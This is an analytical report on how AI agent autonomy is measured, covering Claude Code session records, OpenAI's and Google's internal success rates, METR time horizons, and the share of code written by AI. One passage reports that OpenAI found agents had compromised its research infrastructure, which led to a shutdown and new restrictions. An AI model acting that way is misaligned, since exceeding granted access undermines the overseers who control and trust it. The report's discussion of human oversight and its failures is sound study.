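People and AI systems have since solved more of the set. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems (25%) as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs. More of the problems were solvable than the $300 run had suggested. But the 17 combine everyone's efforts, with no common budget or count of attempts, so the 25% can't be compared with Astra's 3% success rate.

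Leaving out the failures would also have made Astra look very cheap. Together, the cheapest solutions to the five problems cost $1,586, or about $320 per problem. Epoch AI spent more than $220,000 across all its attempts, or at least $44,000 per problem solved.

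## Records of how long agents run and how often people step in

Companies that sell coding agents keep records of ordinary sessions, including the failures that rarely appear in case reports. The records cover far more work than any test, but they are harder to interpret. Users choose which jobs to give the agent, and there are too many sessions for people to grade, so an AI model usually grades them.

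### How long Claude Code works before it stops

In Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code, the median turn (one stretch of work before Claude stops) lasted about 45 seconds. The median had stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was about as stable. Most turns are too short for the agent to do much work before somebody looks at the result.

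The longest turns changed much more. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests it fell because the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, and because people returning from the holidays may have swapped hobby projects for narrower tasks at work.

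New users can lower the 99.9th percentile of turn length even if established users don't change how they work. Suppose one in 1,000 turns by established users lasts more than 45 minutes. If new users take the same number of turns, none that long, then only one in 2,000 of all turns exceeds 45 minutes, and the 99.9th percentile drops.

The rise in the autumn was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the rise came not only from better models but also from users learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work. This is plausible, but the rise could also look smooth if users needed weeks to discover what a new model can do.

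Turn length is a rough measure of autonomy. A model can finish the same job in a shorter turn by running faster or by splitting the work among several subagents working at once. Anthropic's Fast Mode for Claude Opus 4.6 produces text 2.5 times as fast as the standard version, so it could cut a 45-minute turn to as little as 18 minutes without making the agent less autonomous. A turn can also be very long because the agent is stuck.

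Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, an outside study of Claude Code, similarly defines a turn as a run of activity bounded by human input. It combines turns into sessions and links them to productivity data from GitHub. This makes it possible to check whether long runs go along with more finished work, which run length alone can't show.

### Approving less and interrupting more

Claude Code users approve fewer individual steps as they gain experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions turn on full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking permission, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often. According to Anthropic, they interrupt about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

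The two rates can rise together because a user can stop a mistake either by refusing to approve an action or by interrupting the agent. Suppose the agent is about to delete a configuration file that the project needs. A new user sees the approval request and refuses it. An experienced user who has turned off these requests notices the deletion and interrupts the agent. Both users correct the agent, but only the experienced user's correction counts as an interruption. The 5% figure for new users therefore probably understates how often they correct the agent.

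Anthropic offers other explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Some of the rise in auto-approval may also come from people changing the default settings, which require approval for each action, to suit their preferences.

The heaviest users may also have differed from the others from the start. The auto-approval figures cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the study's publication in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the beginning.

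An interruption rate of 9% per turn can still mean people step in during most long sessions. If each turn had an independent 9% chance of being interrupted, people would step in at least once in 61% of ten-turn sessions. At 5% per turn, they would do so in 40%. Real interruptions probably cluster in difficult sessions, which would lower both figures, but a ten-turn job is still much less likely to go uninterrupted than a single turn.

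Anthropic can see only the tool calls of agents that other companies have built on its models. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or editing a file. Anthropic sampled 998,481 of these calls at random and had Claude classify each one. About 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

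Sampling by tool call gives long jobs much more weight. An agent that makes 2,000 calls to write a compiler counts 1,000 times as much as one that makes two calls to fix a typo. When staff checked Claude's classifications by hand, it was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement in a call, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none, for instance because the agent was moderating a message that a person had written. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. But Anthropic can't see what happens after the agent's work leaves its systems, and a customer may have someone review all of it.

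### When the agent stops to ask

On complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask a question more often than users interrupt it. It asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, in a sample of 500,000 sessions. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons it stopped:

| Why Claude stopped | Share |
| --- | --- |
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
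| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

A person who picks one of three designs may be making the most important decision in the project, which is a much larger contribution than removing an obstacle by supplying a password. The first and third rows, which account for nearly half of the stops, mostly involve decisions of this kind. Since answers don't count as interventions, a session can have no interventions even though a person made all the main decisions.

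A model that asked fewer questions would also have longer turns, so it would look more autonomous by this measure whether it had become better at working out what the user wanted or had just started guessing. Anthropic sees Claude's questions as a useful safety property, but notes that Claude may ask unnecessary ones or fail to stop at the right moments.

### Sessions without corrections at Anthropic

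Anthropic's records of its own staff come closer to measuring unassisted success. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest of four task categories doubled, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic interprets this as staff giving Claude more autonomy and getting better results. But the number of interventions per session depends on how people divide up their work. An engineer who starts a new session for each part of a job will have fewer interventions per session than one who does the whole job in a single session, even if both correct the agent equally often.

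Anthropic later reported a much larger improvement. By May 2026, Claude was succeeding at 76% of the most open-ended tasks, up 50 points in six months, which implies a rate of about 26% in November 2025. If the earlier figures came from the same kind of grading, the rate in August 2025 would have been around 13%.

In these open-ended tasks, the problem has no clear specification and the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like. In one example, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and a little text about the problem. Claude went through the running jobs and tested one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging option that caused the crash. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that the work would normally take two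 to three days.

The debugging task was open-ended, but its result was easy to check because the training jobs either crash or keep running. Other open-ended work, such as finding out why a model scores poorly on a test, can produce a convincing but wrong explanation.

The copy of Claude that grades these sessions passes only work that needed no corrections. This standard is strict, but the grader sees only the session itself. If an engineer closes Claude Code and rewrites the code in her editor, or finds a bug a week later, the session may still pass. If she signs off with "thanks, I'll take it from here", she could mean that the work is ready or that she has given up on the agent.

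The judge may also be too lenient. When the Center for AI Safety tried a model judge on freelance projects, the judge passed nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's products as human evaluators did. That work was mostly visual and hard for a model to inspect, so the error can't be carried over to Claude Code, but it is possible to work out what an error would do. If s is the true success rate, f the share of failures that the judge passes and m the share of successes that it fails, then

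measured rate = s(1 − m) + (1 − s)f

The table shows how different values of f would change the true rates, assuming that the judge never marks a successful session as failed (m = 0). The error rates are invented.

| Share of failures the judge passes | True rate, November 2025 | True rate, May 2026 | Rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 26% | 76% | 50 points |
| 20% in both months | 7.5% | 70% | 62.5 points |
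| 5% in November, 40% in May | 22% | 60% | 38 points |

A judge that was equally lenient throughout would make the improvement look smaller than it was, because it would inflate the low early success rate more than the high later one. The improvement would look too large only if the judge had become more lenient, which could happen if newer models make mistakes that are harder to spot. Even in the third row, the success rate nearly triples, so only a very large change in the judge could explain the whole rise.

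Another possible explanation is that the tasks changed. Anthropic warns that changes in workload can cause short-term fluctuations. Staff who have seen Claude solve one open-ended problem will probably bring it others, which may be easier or harder than the ones they tried in November. The company also reports that the rate at which staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude has fallen steadily for a year, including on the most complex tasks. This makes a short-term fluctuation unlikely, but the tasks may still have changed over that time.

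### How OpenAI grades its researchers' sessions

For its September 2026 post, OpenAI used an "agentic classifier", an AI system that can take several steps to investigate a session before labelling it. The classifier labelled how long a person would need for the task, whether the agent succeeded and whether anybody intervened. When OpenAI grouped tasks by the time a person would need, success rates generally rose in several of the groups from January to July. OpenAI adds that agents still needed significant steering, especially on more complex tasks, and over half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks in the last six months of the data had at least one intervention.

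OpenAI calculated the rates without sessions whose outcome the classifier could not determine. It also left out any point on its chart with fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 users. The data cover most, but not all, of its researchers' use of coding agents. "Researcher" means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

These choices can change the result a great deal. Imagine 100 sessions in which the agent clearly succeeded in 40, clearly failed in 40 and had an uncertain outcome in 20. A person had to intervene in 22 of the 40 successes. By OpenAI's September method, the success rate is 50%, or 40 out of 80. Anthropic's rule counts only the 18 successes without intervention, so the rate is 18% if the uncertain sessions stay in the total.

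Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably raises the success rate. Outcomes are easiest to classify when there is a test result, a merged change or a finished training run, and agents tend to do better on work that is easy to check.

Some of OpenAI's evidence doesn't depend on a classifier. Researchers have been posting fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and as far as OpenAI knows, they have not moved to another channel staffed by people. Several teams that held office hours to help with experiments have seen attendance fall, and one has stopped holding them. People would be unlikely to stop asking their colleagues if the agents' answers were usually wrong, so this is good evidence for one kind of task, answering questions about internal systems.

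### Success rates from March to October 2026

OpenAI published newer figures on 18 November in a second post, subtitled *The jagged frontier*. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on 2–4 hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% on 4–8 hour tasks.

TechRadar writes that agents completed these tasks "without human intervention", and the headline of Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) makes the same claim. But OpenAI's September method counted a task as a success even if people had helped. If the November method did the same, and half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks still needed an intervention, agents completed about 17% of such tasks unassisted.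 Naam writes in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that OpenAI also updated its method between the two posts. The two sets of rates therefore shouldn't be joined into one series.

The four rates allow a rough estimate of the task length at which agents succeed half the time. The estimates in the lower half of the table come from drawing a curve like METR's through the middle of each range (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours).

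| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Estimated length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Estimated length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% length grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. The 80% length hardly grew, because success rates fell off more gradually with length in October than in March. The 80% estimates are much less reliable, because they extend the curve to tasks about a tenth as long as the shortest in the data. Still, Naam, who worked from the companies' charts, also found that OpenAI's 80% length grew slowly between June and October. Agents seem to have become much more likely to finish a half-day task, but not much more dependable on short ones.

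The rates vary widely by kind of work, which the averages don't show. The table combines figures from Infobae and the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Task given to the agent | Estimated success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
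| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving systems | 25% |

Inference and serving systems are the software that runs a finished model for its users. For broader categories, TechRadar reports August to October rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

Agents did badly at writing code, even though other AI companies and open-source projects already merge a lot of agent-written code. But an engineer may have corrected that code several times before it was merged, and the serving code for a model with many users has to be fast as well as correct. Watching a training run requires much less of the agent. It has to notice and report problems, and a person can usually tell from the run itself whether the agent was right.

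OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A success rate of 35% on 4–8 hour tasks a month later doesn't contradict this claim, because the definition allows for human direction and sets no minimum success rate. But a manager who assigned such tasks to a human intern would expect usable work more than a third of the time.

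### More agents and less attention for each

OpenAI's researchers were running far more agents by October. At the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, the median researcher's daily use cost more than $600 in mid-August, $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. At the 90th percentile, the cost rose from more than $7,000 to $23,000 over the same period. Infobae reports that agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. About two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once at their daily peak. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that more than 10% ran at least 16.

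This total equals 319 agent-hours per researcher per week, or about two agents running day and night. A researcher who spent a 40-hour week only watching her agents could give each agent-hour seven and a half minutes of attention. She also attends meetings, reads results and plans experiments, so she can give them much less.

With so little attention available, a drop in interventions could mean that the agents make fewer mistakes or that nobody is looking when they make them. Unnoticed mistakes would be less of a problem if they reliably showed up later in the success rate, but TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can still contain errors that take a person substantial effort to correct. A classifier reading the session may miss these errors, just as a researcher glancing at the result may.

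The spending figures are an even weaker measure of how much work gets done. An agent that repeats a broken experiment all night uses a lot of computing time, and a researcher may run 16 agents on one problem expecting to keep only the best result. OpenAI did see other activity increase, and the number of experiments per active experimenter was at a record high in August. But its supply of computing power had also grown, which OpenAI names as a complication.

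### Google's internal figures

Google published a chart of success by task length with its Gemini 4 Argon model in the autumn of 2026. The chart covers only one period, so it can't show a trend. From it, Naam estimates that AI models at Google succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about nine minutes. His equivalent figure for OpenAI is 16 minutes.

He derived both figures himself. For OpenAI, he raised the reported success rates to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. That makes sense for estimating what the models can do. Someone who wants to know how often a researcher can leave the task unattended should probably use the unadjusted rate, since the researcher still has to step in when a request is ambiguous or a tool breaks. He describes only the OpenAI figure as adjusted, so the gap between nine and 16 minutes may come more from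 the adjustment than from differences between the models.

Google is more cautious than its competitors about the effect of its agents. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research and development. It also finds that some components of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved. A high failure rate on all but the shortest tasks would help explain both findings.

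Naam makes little use of Anthropic's data because he thinks Anthropic has published much less detail than OpenAI. Anthropic reports success by how open-ended a task is, and labels like "open-ended" or "substantial" can't be converted into hours, so its 76% can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 35% and 46%. The gap is more puzzling given the difference in grading rules, since a rule that excludes corrected work should give Anthropic the lower rate. The published figures don't show whether Anthropic's agents are better, its staff choose more suitable tasks, or its judge is more generous.

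### Which tasks people hand over

All of these success rates depend on what people chose to delegate. An agent's rate will go up when engineers take over the kinds of jobs it keeps failing at, and may go down when its successes lead them to give it harder ones. According to Infobae, OpenAI warned that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate.

OpenAI's data suggest that such changes occurred. Its agents' output grew in every category of work between January and August, and OpenAI named technical help and monitoring runs among the categories with notable increases. These two categories had the highest success rates in the November figures. If they also became a larger share of the 2–4 hour tasks, the overall success rate would have risen even if the agents had not improved.

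Monitoring succeeds 79% of the time and writing serving code 25%, a difference of 54 percentage points. If agents had improved at neither, raising the average success rate by 23 points would have required about 43% of all tasks to shift from writing serving code to monitoring. That would be an extreme change in seven months, even for researchers whose habits were changing quickly, so the agents very likely improved. But the calculation doesn't cover changes within a category, where researchers may also have learned to write clearer requests and to avoid the kinds of serving code that agents get wrong. The published rates can't show how much this contributed.

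OpenAI also describes a shift in the other direction, with researchers increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks. Sorting tasks by length removes some of this effect, but a vague four-hour task is still harder than a well-specified one. The classifier also only estimates the number of hours. If it underestimates how long unfamiliar work would take a person, some hard eight-hour tasks will end up in the 2–4 hour group and lower that group's success rate.

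To separate the effect of better agents from that of better delegation, researchers could save a sample of real requests from March, with the code as it stood then, and run newer agents on them. Alternatively, they could list their tasks for the week and randomly assign some to an agent. Random assignment would also cover work that people now rarely delegate, such as high-level planning. Such planning still makes up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents produce, so session records contain very little evidence about how well they would do it.

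## Why workplace records show less autonomy than tests

METR's tests give the best models of early 2026 time horizons of 12 hours or more, but in October, OpenAI's agents completed only about a third of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. For a direct comparison, we can use Claude Mythos Preview, which has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Naam puts its 80% horizon at four hours on METR's chart. The middle column shows predictions from a logistic curve through those two points, and the last column shows the rates OpenAI published in November.

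| Human time of the task | Success predicted from METR's tests | Success at OpenAI, October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2–4 hours | 85% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 74% | 35% |

The comparison is rough, and it uses a model from a different company. But the real gap is probably wider, because 16 hours is a lower bound and OpenAI had newer models by October. Allowing for either would raise the predictions.

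### Naam's argument

Naam concludes that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly wrong about real work. He starts with METR's 80% horizons, which rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours for Claude Mythos Preview. For newer models, he relies on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Among the models METR tested, the 80% horizon doubled for about every five-point increase in ECI. A model ten points above Mythos Preview would therefore get an 80% horizon of about 16 hours.

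He then compares these with the 80% horizons he derived from companies' own records, about 9 minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI. OpenAI's charts show monthly success rates, so he can also track its horizon over time. He says the uncertainty in his adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools doesn't change his overall conclusions much.

The test horizons he estimates from ECI scores are 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's records and 41 times as long as the one in Google's, which implies test horizons of about 8.8 hours and 6.2 hours. For *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research, he finds a more than 100-fold gap.

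A constant gap would only delay the predicted progress. If the horizon for real work doubled every 131 days, it would grow 33-fold in about 22 months. Naam acknowledges that exponential growth can quickly overcome such gaps, so his case against the forecasts depends on his claim that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* predicted.

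The comparison with *AI 2027* is less damaging to the AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast, than it looks. *AI 2027* made the forecast in METR's units and, as Naam acknowledges, warned that real work might differ significantly from benchmarks. The group has since revised the forecast.

### Counting unassisted successes

The horizons from company records describe unassisted work only if the success rates leave out tasks that a person helped with. In OpenAI's September data, over half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks had at least one intervention.

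Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks of this length and succeed at 70 (an invented figure). If people intervened in more than half of those successes, they helped with at least 36. Agents therefore succeeded without help on at most 34% of the tasks, less than half the overall success rate.

OpenAI's statement that people stepped in on more than half of 4–8 hour jobs applies only to successful jobs. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work* left out that restriction. In the example, people would have stepped in on 41% of all tasks if they had also done so on five of the 30 failures, and on 61% if they had done so on 25 of them.

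OpenAI's November rates probably count only unassisted successes. The company writes that agents complete nearly half of 2–4 hour tasks "on their own", and it calls the 79% rate for monitoring training runs an "autonomous agent success rate". If that wording is accurate, the unassisted rate on 4–8 hour tasks is 35%, not the roughly 17% that the September method would give.

### What an intervention shows

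OpenAI wrote in September that agents "still require significant human steering to be successful". In its records, people often steered the agents that succeeded, but this doesn't show that those agents would have failed without steering, because a person may step in to save ten minutes or to change the goal.

In the example, 34 tasks succeeded alone and 36 with help. Let r be the share of the 36 that would have succeeded anyway. If the 30 failures would have failed in any case, the success rate without any interventions would be

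(34 + 36r) / 100

The last column of the table gives an estimated 50% horizon, calculated by treating the tasks as 5.7 hours long and using the slope of 0.46 from the worked example of METR's method.

| Assisted successes that didn't need the help | Success rate without interventions | Implied 50% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 34% | 2.1 hours |
| Half | 52% | 6.4 hours |
| All | 70% | 20 hours |

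The same records could therefore mean a horizon of two hours or 20.

Anthropic's study of why people interrupt Claude Code allows a rough estimate of r. In that study, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and another 7% came from users who wanted to do the next step themselves, such as testing or deploying the code. If 32% of OpenAI's interventions were also essential, r would be 0.68 for tasks with one intervention. For tasks with three interventions, about the average per session among Anthropic's staff in December 2025, r would be 0.31 (0.68 cubed, treating the interventions as independent). The success rate without interventions would be between 45% and 58%. This is only a guess, because the two companies may not count the same things and an agent might have found some of the missing context itself.

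Counts of unassisted successes can also overstate autonomy. People tend to step in when they see trouble, so the tasks they leave alone include easy ones and ones nobody was watching. If the classifier missed faults in six of the 34 unassisted successes, only 28 tasks succeeded without help.

Comparing the success rates of sessions with and without interventions also would not show whether the interventions helped. The agents that get the most help may fail most often because they have the hardest tasks, just as patients in intensive care die more often than other patients because they are sicker.

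A researcher can test whether a correction was needed by running the same session with and without it. When somebody types a correction, the software could save the code and the conversation, then continue one copy with the correction and another without it. Among sessions that succeeded with the correction, the share whose uncorrected copies also succeeded would estimate r. Anthropic's April experiment made a related comparison, in which agents scored higher with assigned research directions. But people gave those directions at the start, so the experiment doesn't show how much a correction partway through helps.

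### Other reasons for the gap

Much of the 33-fold gap may come from context that isn't written down. In METR's small experiment, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long one of the company's own researchers would need, a task it rates at 16 minutes might take a contractor between 80 minutes and nearly five hours. The gap from 8.8 hours would then be between about twofold and sevenfold. Naam allows for up to a tenfold difference between the two groups, which would still leave a 3.3-fold gap.

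If missing context is the main problem, agents should do much better when they can read the notes, past discussions and records of failed experiments that researchers draw on. A company could test this by giving a random half of its agents access to them.

Unclear goals probably explain less of the gap. Naam allowed for ambiguous requests and still found a 33-fold gap, and changed requirements account for only 5% of interruptions in Claude Code. If unclear goals matter more than this, agents should succeed much more often when they have to clear up any doubts with the researcher before starting.

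People may also apply a stricter standard than tests do. When METR used maintainers' verdicts instead of tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% horizon fell from 50 minutes to eight. It's less clear that OpenAI's records reflect such a standard. The September classifier covered only tasks where it could find a "ground truth outcome", and for some tasks this may have been little more than a passing test. A large number of failed sessions in which the researcher rejected code that had passed its tests would support this explanation.

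Unlike METR's mostly self-contained tasks, work in a company involves systems that other people are using and changing. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 35% of training-run launches but 79% of monitoring jobs. Shared systems may explain this difference, since a launch probably depends on more shared software and permissions, but launching a run may also just be harder. If shared systems are the cause, agents should do much better at the same launch in an isolated copy of the system. Their failures in the shared system should also involve permissions and broken tools more often than bad reasoning.

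Company records can also combine results from older and newer models, whereas METR gives each model its own horizon. Suppose half of a company's agents run on a model with a 12-hour horizon and half on one with a three-hour horizon. With a slope of 0.46, the newer model would succeed on 62% of 5.7-hour tasks and the older one on 40%, so the records would show 51%. Reporting each model's success rate separately would reveal the difference. Combined records can also look better than tests of public models if they include stronger unreleased ones. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic had three unreleased models whose training finished between July and October.

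Context and standards alone could account for most of the 33-fold gap, since a factor of five for context times a factor of six for standards is 30. The two factors overlap, though, because maintainers reject some changes that an agent got wrong for lack of context. Both factors also come from 2025 models, and the standards factor applies to 50% horizons. Still, METR's own experiments gave reason to expect a very large gap. The gap is therefore good evidence against reading METR's horizons as forecasts of real work, but weak evidence that METR mismeasured its own tasks.

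### The deployment overhang

In February, Anthropic argued that agents could handle more autonomy than people gave them, a gap it called a "deployment overhang". Its evidence was that Claude Code's longest turns had grown smoothly in length and that its own staff had gotten better results while intervening less.

Anthropic noted that METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of nearly five hours, while only one Claude Code turn in 1,000 lasted longer than about 42 minutes. It warned against comparing the two directly because METR's figure measures how long tasks take people, while the Claude Code figure measures how long the agent runs, and because METR's tests involve no human interaction or real consequences. If the agent worked five times as fast as a person, it would finish a five-hour task in an hour, so the gap between the two figures would be smaller than it looks.

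Restrictions on agents could also keep them from working as autonomously as they can. About 80% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or required human approval. An agent that isn't allowed to deploy code has to stop before deployment, however capable it is.

The staff figures are consistent with an overhang, but Claude also improved between August and December, which alone could explain why success rose and interventions fell. A better test would be to ask a randomly chosen group of users not to intervene in the first hour unless the agent was about to do damage. If their agents succeeded as often as everyone else's, the usual interventions in that hour would have been unnecessary.

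An overhang could explain short turns and frequent interventions, but not why OpenAI's agents failed at most 4–8 hour tasks. Success rates should be high if researchers delegated only what agents could easily do, but by October they were delegating many tasks that agents failed more often than they completed. Delegating these tasks may still be sensible, since a failed attempt takes little of a researcher's time if she can recognise it quickly. Claude Code users may have had an overhang in early 2026, but OpenAI's researchers seem to have used up much of theirs by October, at least on longer tasks.

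### Whether the gap is growing

Naam's claim that the gap is widening depends heavily on using the 80% success rate. OpenAI's November figures imply that the 50% horizon grew about 2.6-fold from March to October. METR's horizon, doubling every 131 days, would have grown 3.1-fold over the same period. The gap at 50% so widened by about a fifth, which is well within the uncertainty of both figures. At 80%, OpenAI's horizon grew from about 13 minutes to 16, so the gap widened about 2.5-fold.

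But the 80% horizon is harder to estimate, and Naam's comparison covers only the four months from June to October. METR's trend would produce slightly less than one doubling in that time, so the dispute is over whether a single doubling happened. Changes in what researchers delegate may also have affected the rates.

OpenAI also tightened its security during those four months. On 20 July, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down the container service it used for training. It restored the service with significant new restrictions, and research teams had to reorganise their work around them. If the restrictions made launching a training run more complicated, equally capable agents could have failed more often in August than in June. In that case, their success rate should have dropped after 20 July for launching runs but stayed about the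 same for answering technical questions.

METR's update of 20 November, by Kinniment and colleagues, partly supports Naam's essay. Newsroom America reports that METR found models weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. If progress on checkable tasks carries over poorly to other work, the gap between test results and workplace records will grow as researchers delegate more of that other work.

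METR's report on Anthropic, from earlier in November, is harder to reconcile with Naam's picture of slow progress. The Indian Express reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, used mainly as a research assistant by people who remained in control. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.)

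Naam objects that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but this does not rule out other kinds of spending. The scores also come from benchmarks, which Naam distrusts as evidence.

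Agents can speed up research without being reliable on their own. If a researcher gives the same half-day task to four agents, each with a 35% chance of success, and their failures are independent, at least one will succeed 82% of the time. Agents running the same model often fail on the same tasks, so the real figure would be lower. The researcher would also have to work out which of the four results was right.

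## The share of code and research attributed to AI

AI companies publish figures for how much of their own output comes from AI. Google says that AI generates 75% of its new code, which engineers then approve. Anthropic attributes more than 80% of the lines of code it merged in May 2026 to Claude. These shares are the same whether an agent got the code right on the first attempt or after several corrections.

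### What the code shares count

Anthropic's 80% figure covers only lines merged to production, the code its working systems run on. Its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more also include scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the 80% conservative because its attribution software misses some of Claude's lines and some of the remaining lines are in files that no person wrote.

Another of Anthropic's figures supports this. Its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If people had written all of the roughly 20% of lines not attributed to Claude, the typical engineer would have written about 1.6 times their entire 2024 daily output by hand. That is hard to believe, and one employee reported not having written any code for about five months.

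The share also depends on the unit a company counts, such as lines or whole changes. Suppose an engineer writes a 20-line function and an agent adds 80 lines of tests. AI wrote 80% of the lines, but a company that labels whole changes could count this one as entirely AI-written, because an agent contributed, or entirely human-written, because a person wrote the function. The percentages from Google and Anthropic are therefore a poor guide to which company relies more on AI.

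Anthropic now has a copy of Claude check every proposed code change for bugs and security flaws before it is merged. The company tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. If the reviewer finds a bug in an agent's work and the agent fixes it, no person has corrected the mistake, so human correction can become rarer without agents making fewer mistakes.

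Claude's share of the code also grew before its code matched the quality of human-written code. The share was a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code launched in February 2025. Many Anthropic staff think Claude's code was still worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not all staff agree.

### Eight times as much code per engineer

Lines of code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic stayed level from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025 and rose faster in 2026. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because counting lines measures quantity rather than quality. The company doesn't reward people for writing more lines, so engineers have little reason to pad their code, but an agent may write longer code than a person would for the same job.

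Kwa (2026), first author on METR's time-horizon paper, estimates from the eightfold increase that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's total output, assuming that each line of code is as good and as wordy as before 2025. He presents this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree. He notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

As a simplified example, suppose coding took half of researchers' time before agents (an invented share) and other work, such as planning experiments, took the rest. If every line of code needs a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding can at most double researchers' output and the amount of code they can use. An eightfold increase in useful code therefore means that researchers can substitute code for some of the other work, for instance by running five experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to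 run.

A common assumption in economics, the Cobb–Douglas production function, allows for partial substitution:

output = code^c × (other work)^(1 − c)

Here c is the share of time that coding takes. Under this formula, researchers do best by keeping the same split of time, so eight times as much code means coding has become eight times as fast. With c = 0.5, total output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. If code could replace other work completely, researchers would spend all their time coding. They would get eight times as much code by coding for twice as long at four times the speed, and their total output would rise fourfold.

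Both results are above two, but they depend on the starting assumptions. If coding had taken a quarter of researchers' time, the Cobb–Douglas formula would give an uplift of 1.7. If coding had taken half their time, but each new line were worth half as much as an old one, it would give 2.0. With both changes, the uplift would be 1.4.

One reader of Kwa's note objected that faster coding lets people test more product ideas without finding good ones any more often. Anthropic's example of extra work had a clearer benefit. In April 2026, Claude delivered more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years. Anthropic says the work wouldn't otherwise have been done, so the four years shouldn't be counted as labour saved.

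### Output compared with results

Output counts are more informative alongside a measure of what happened to the output. He et al. studied 802 developers and found 2.09 times as many pull requests with AI, while merge rates and revert rates (how often merged changes were later undone) stayed flat. If the additional pull requests had been much worse than the others, reviewers would probably have rejected a larger share or developers would have reverted more.

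As an invented example, suppose developers used to open 100 pull requests, merge 80 and later revert two of those. They would now open 209 and, at the same rates, merge about 167 and revert about four. They would finish roughly twice as many changes, but reviewers would also have twice as many to read. The merge rate doesn't show how many rounds of revision each change needed, so it could stay flat even if agents' work needed more correction than people's.

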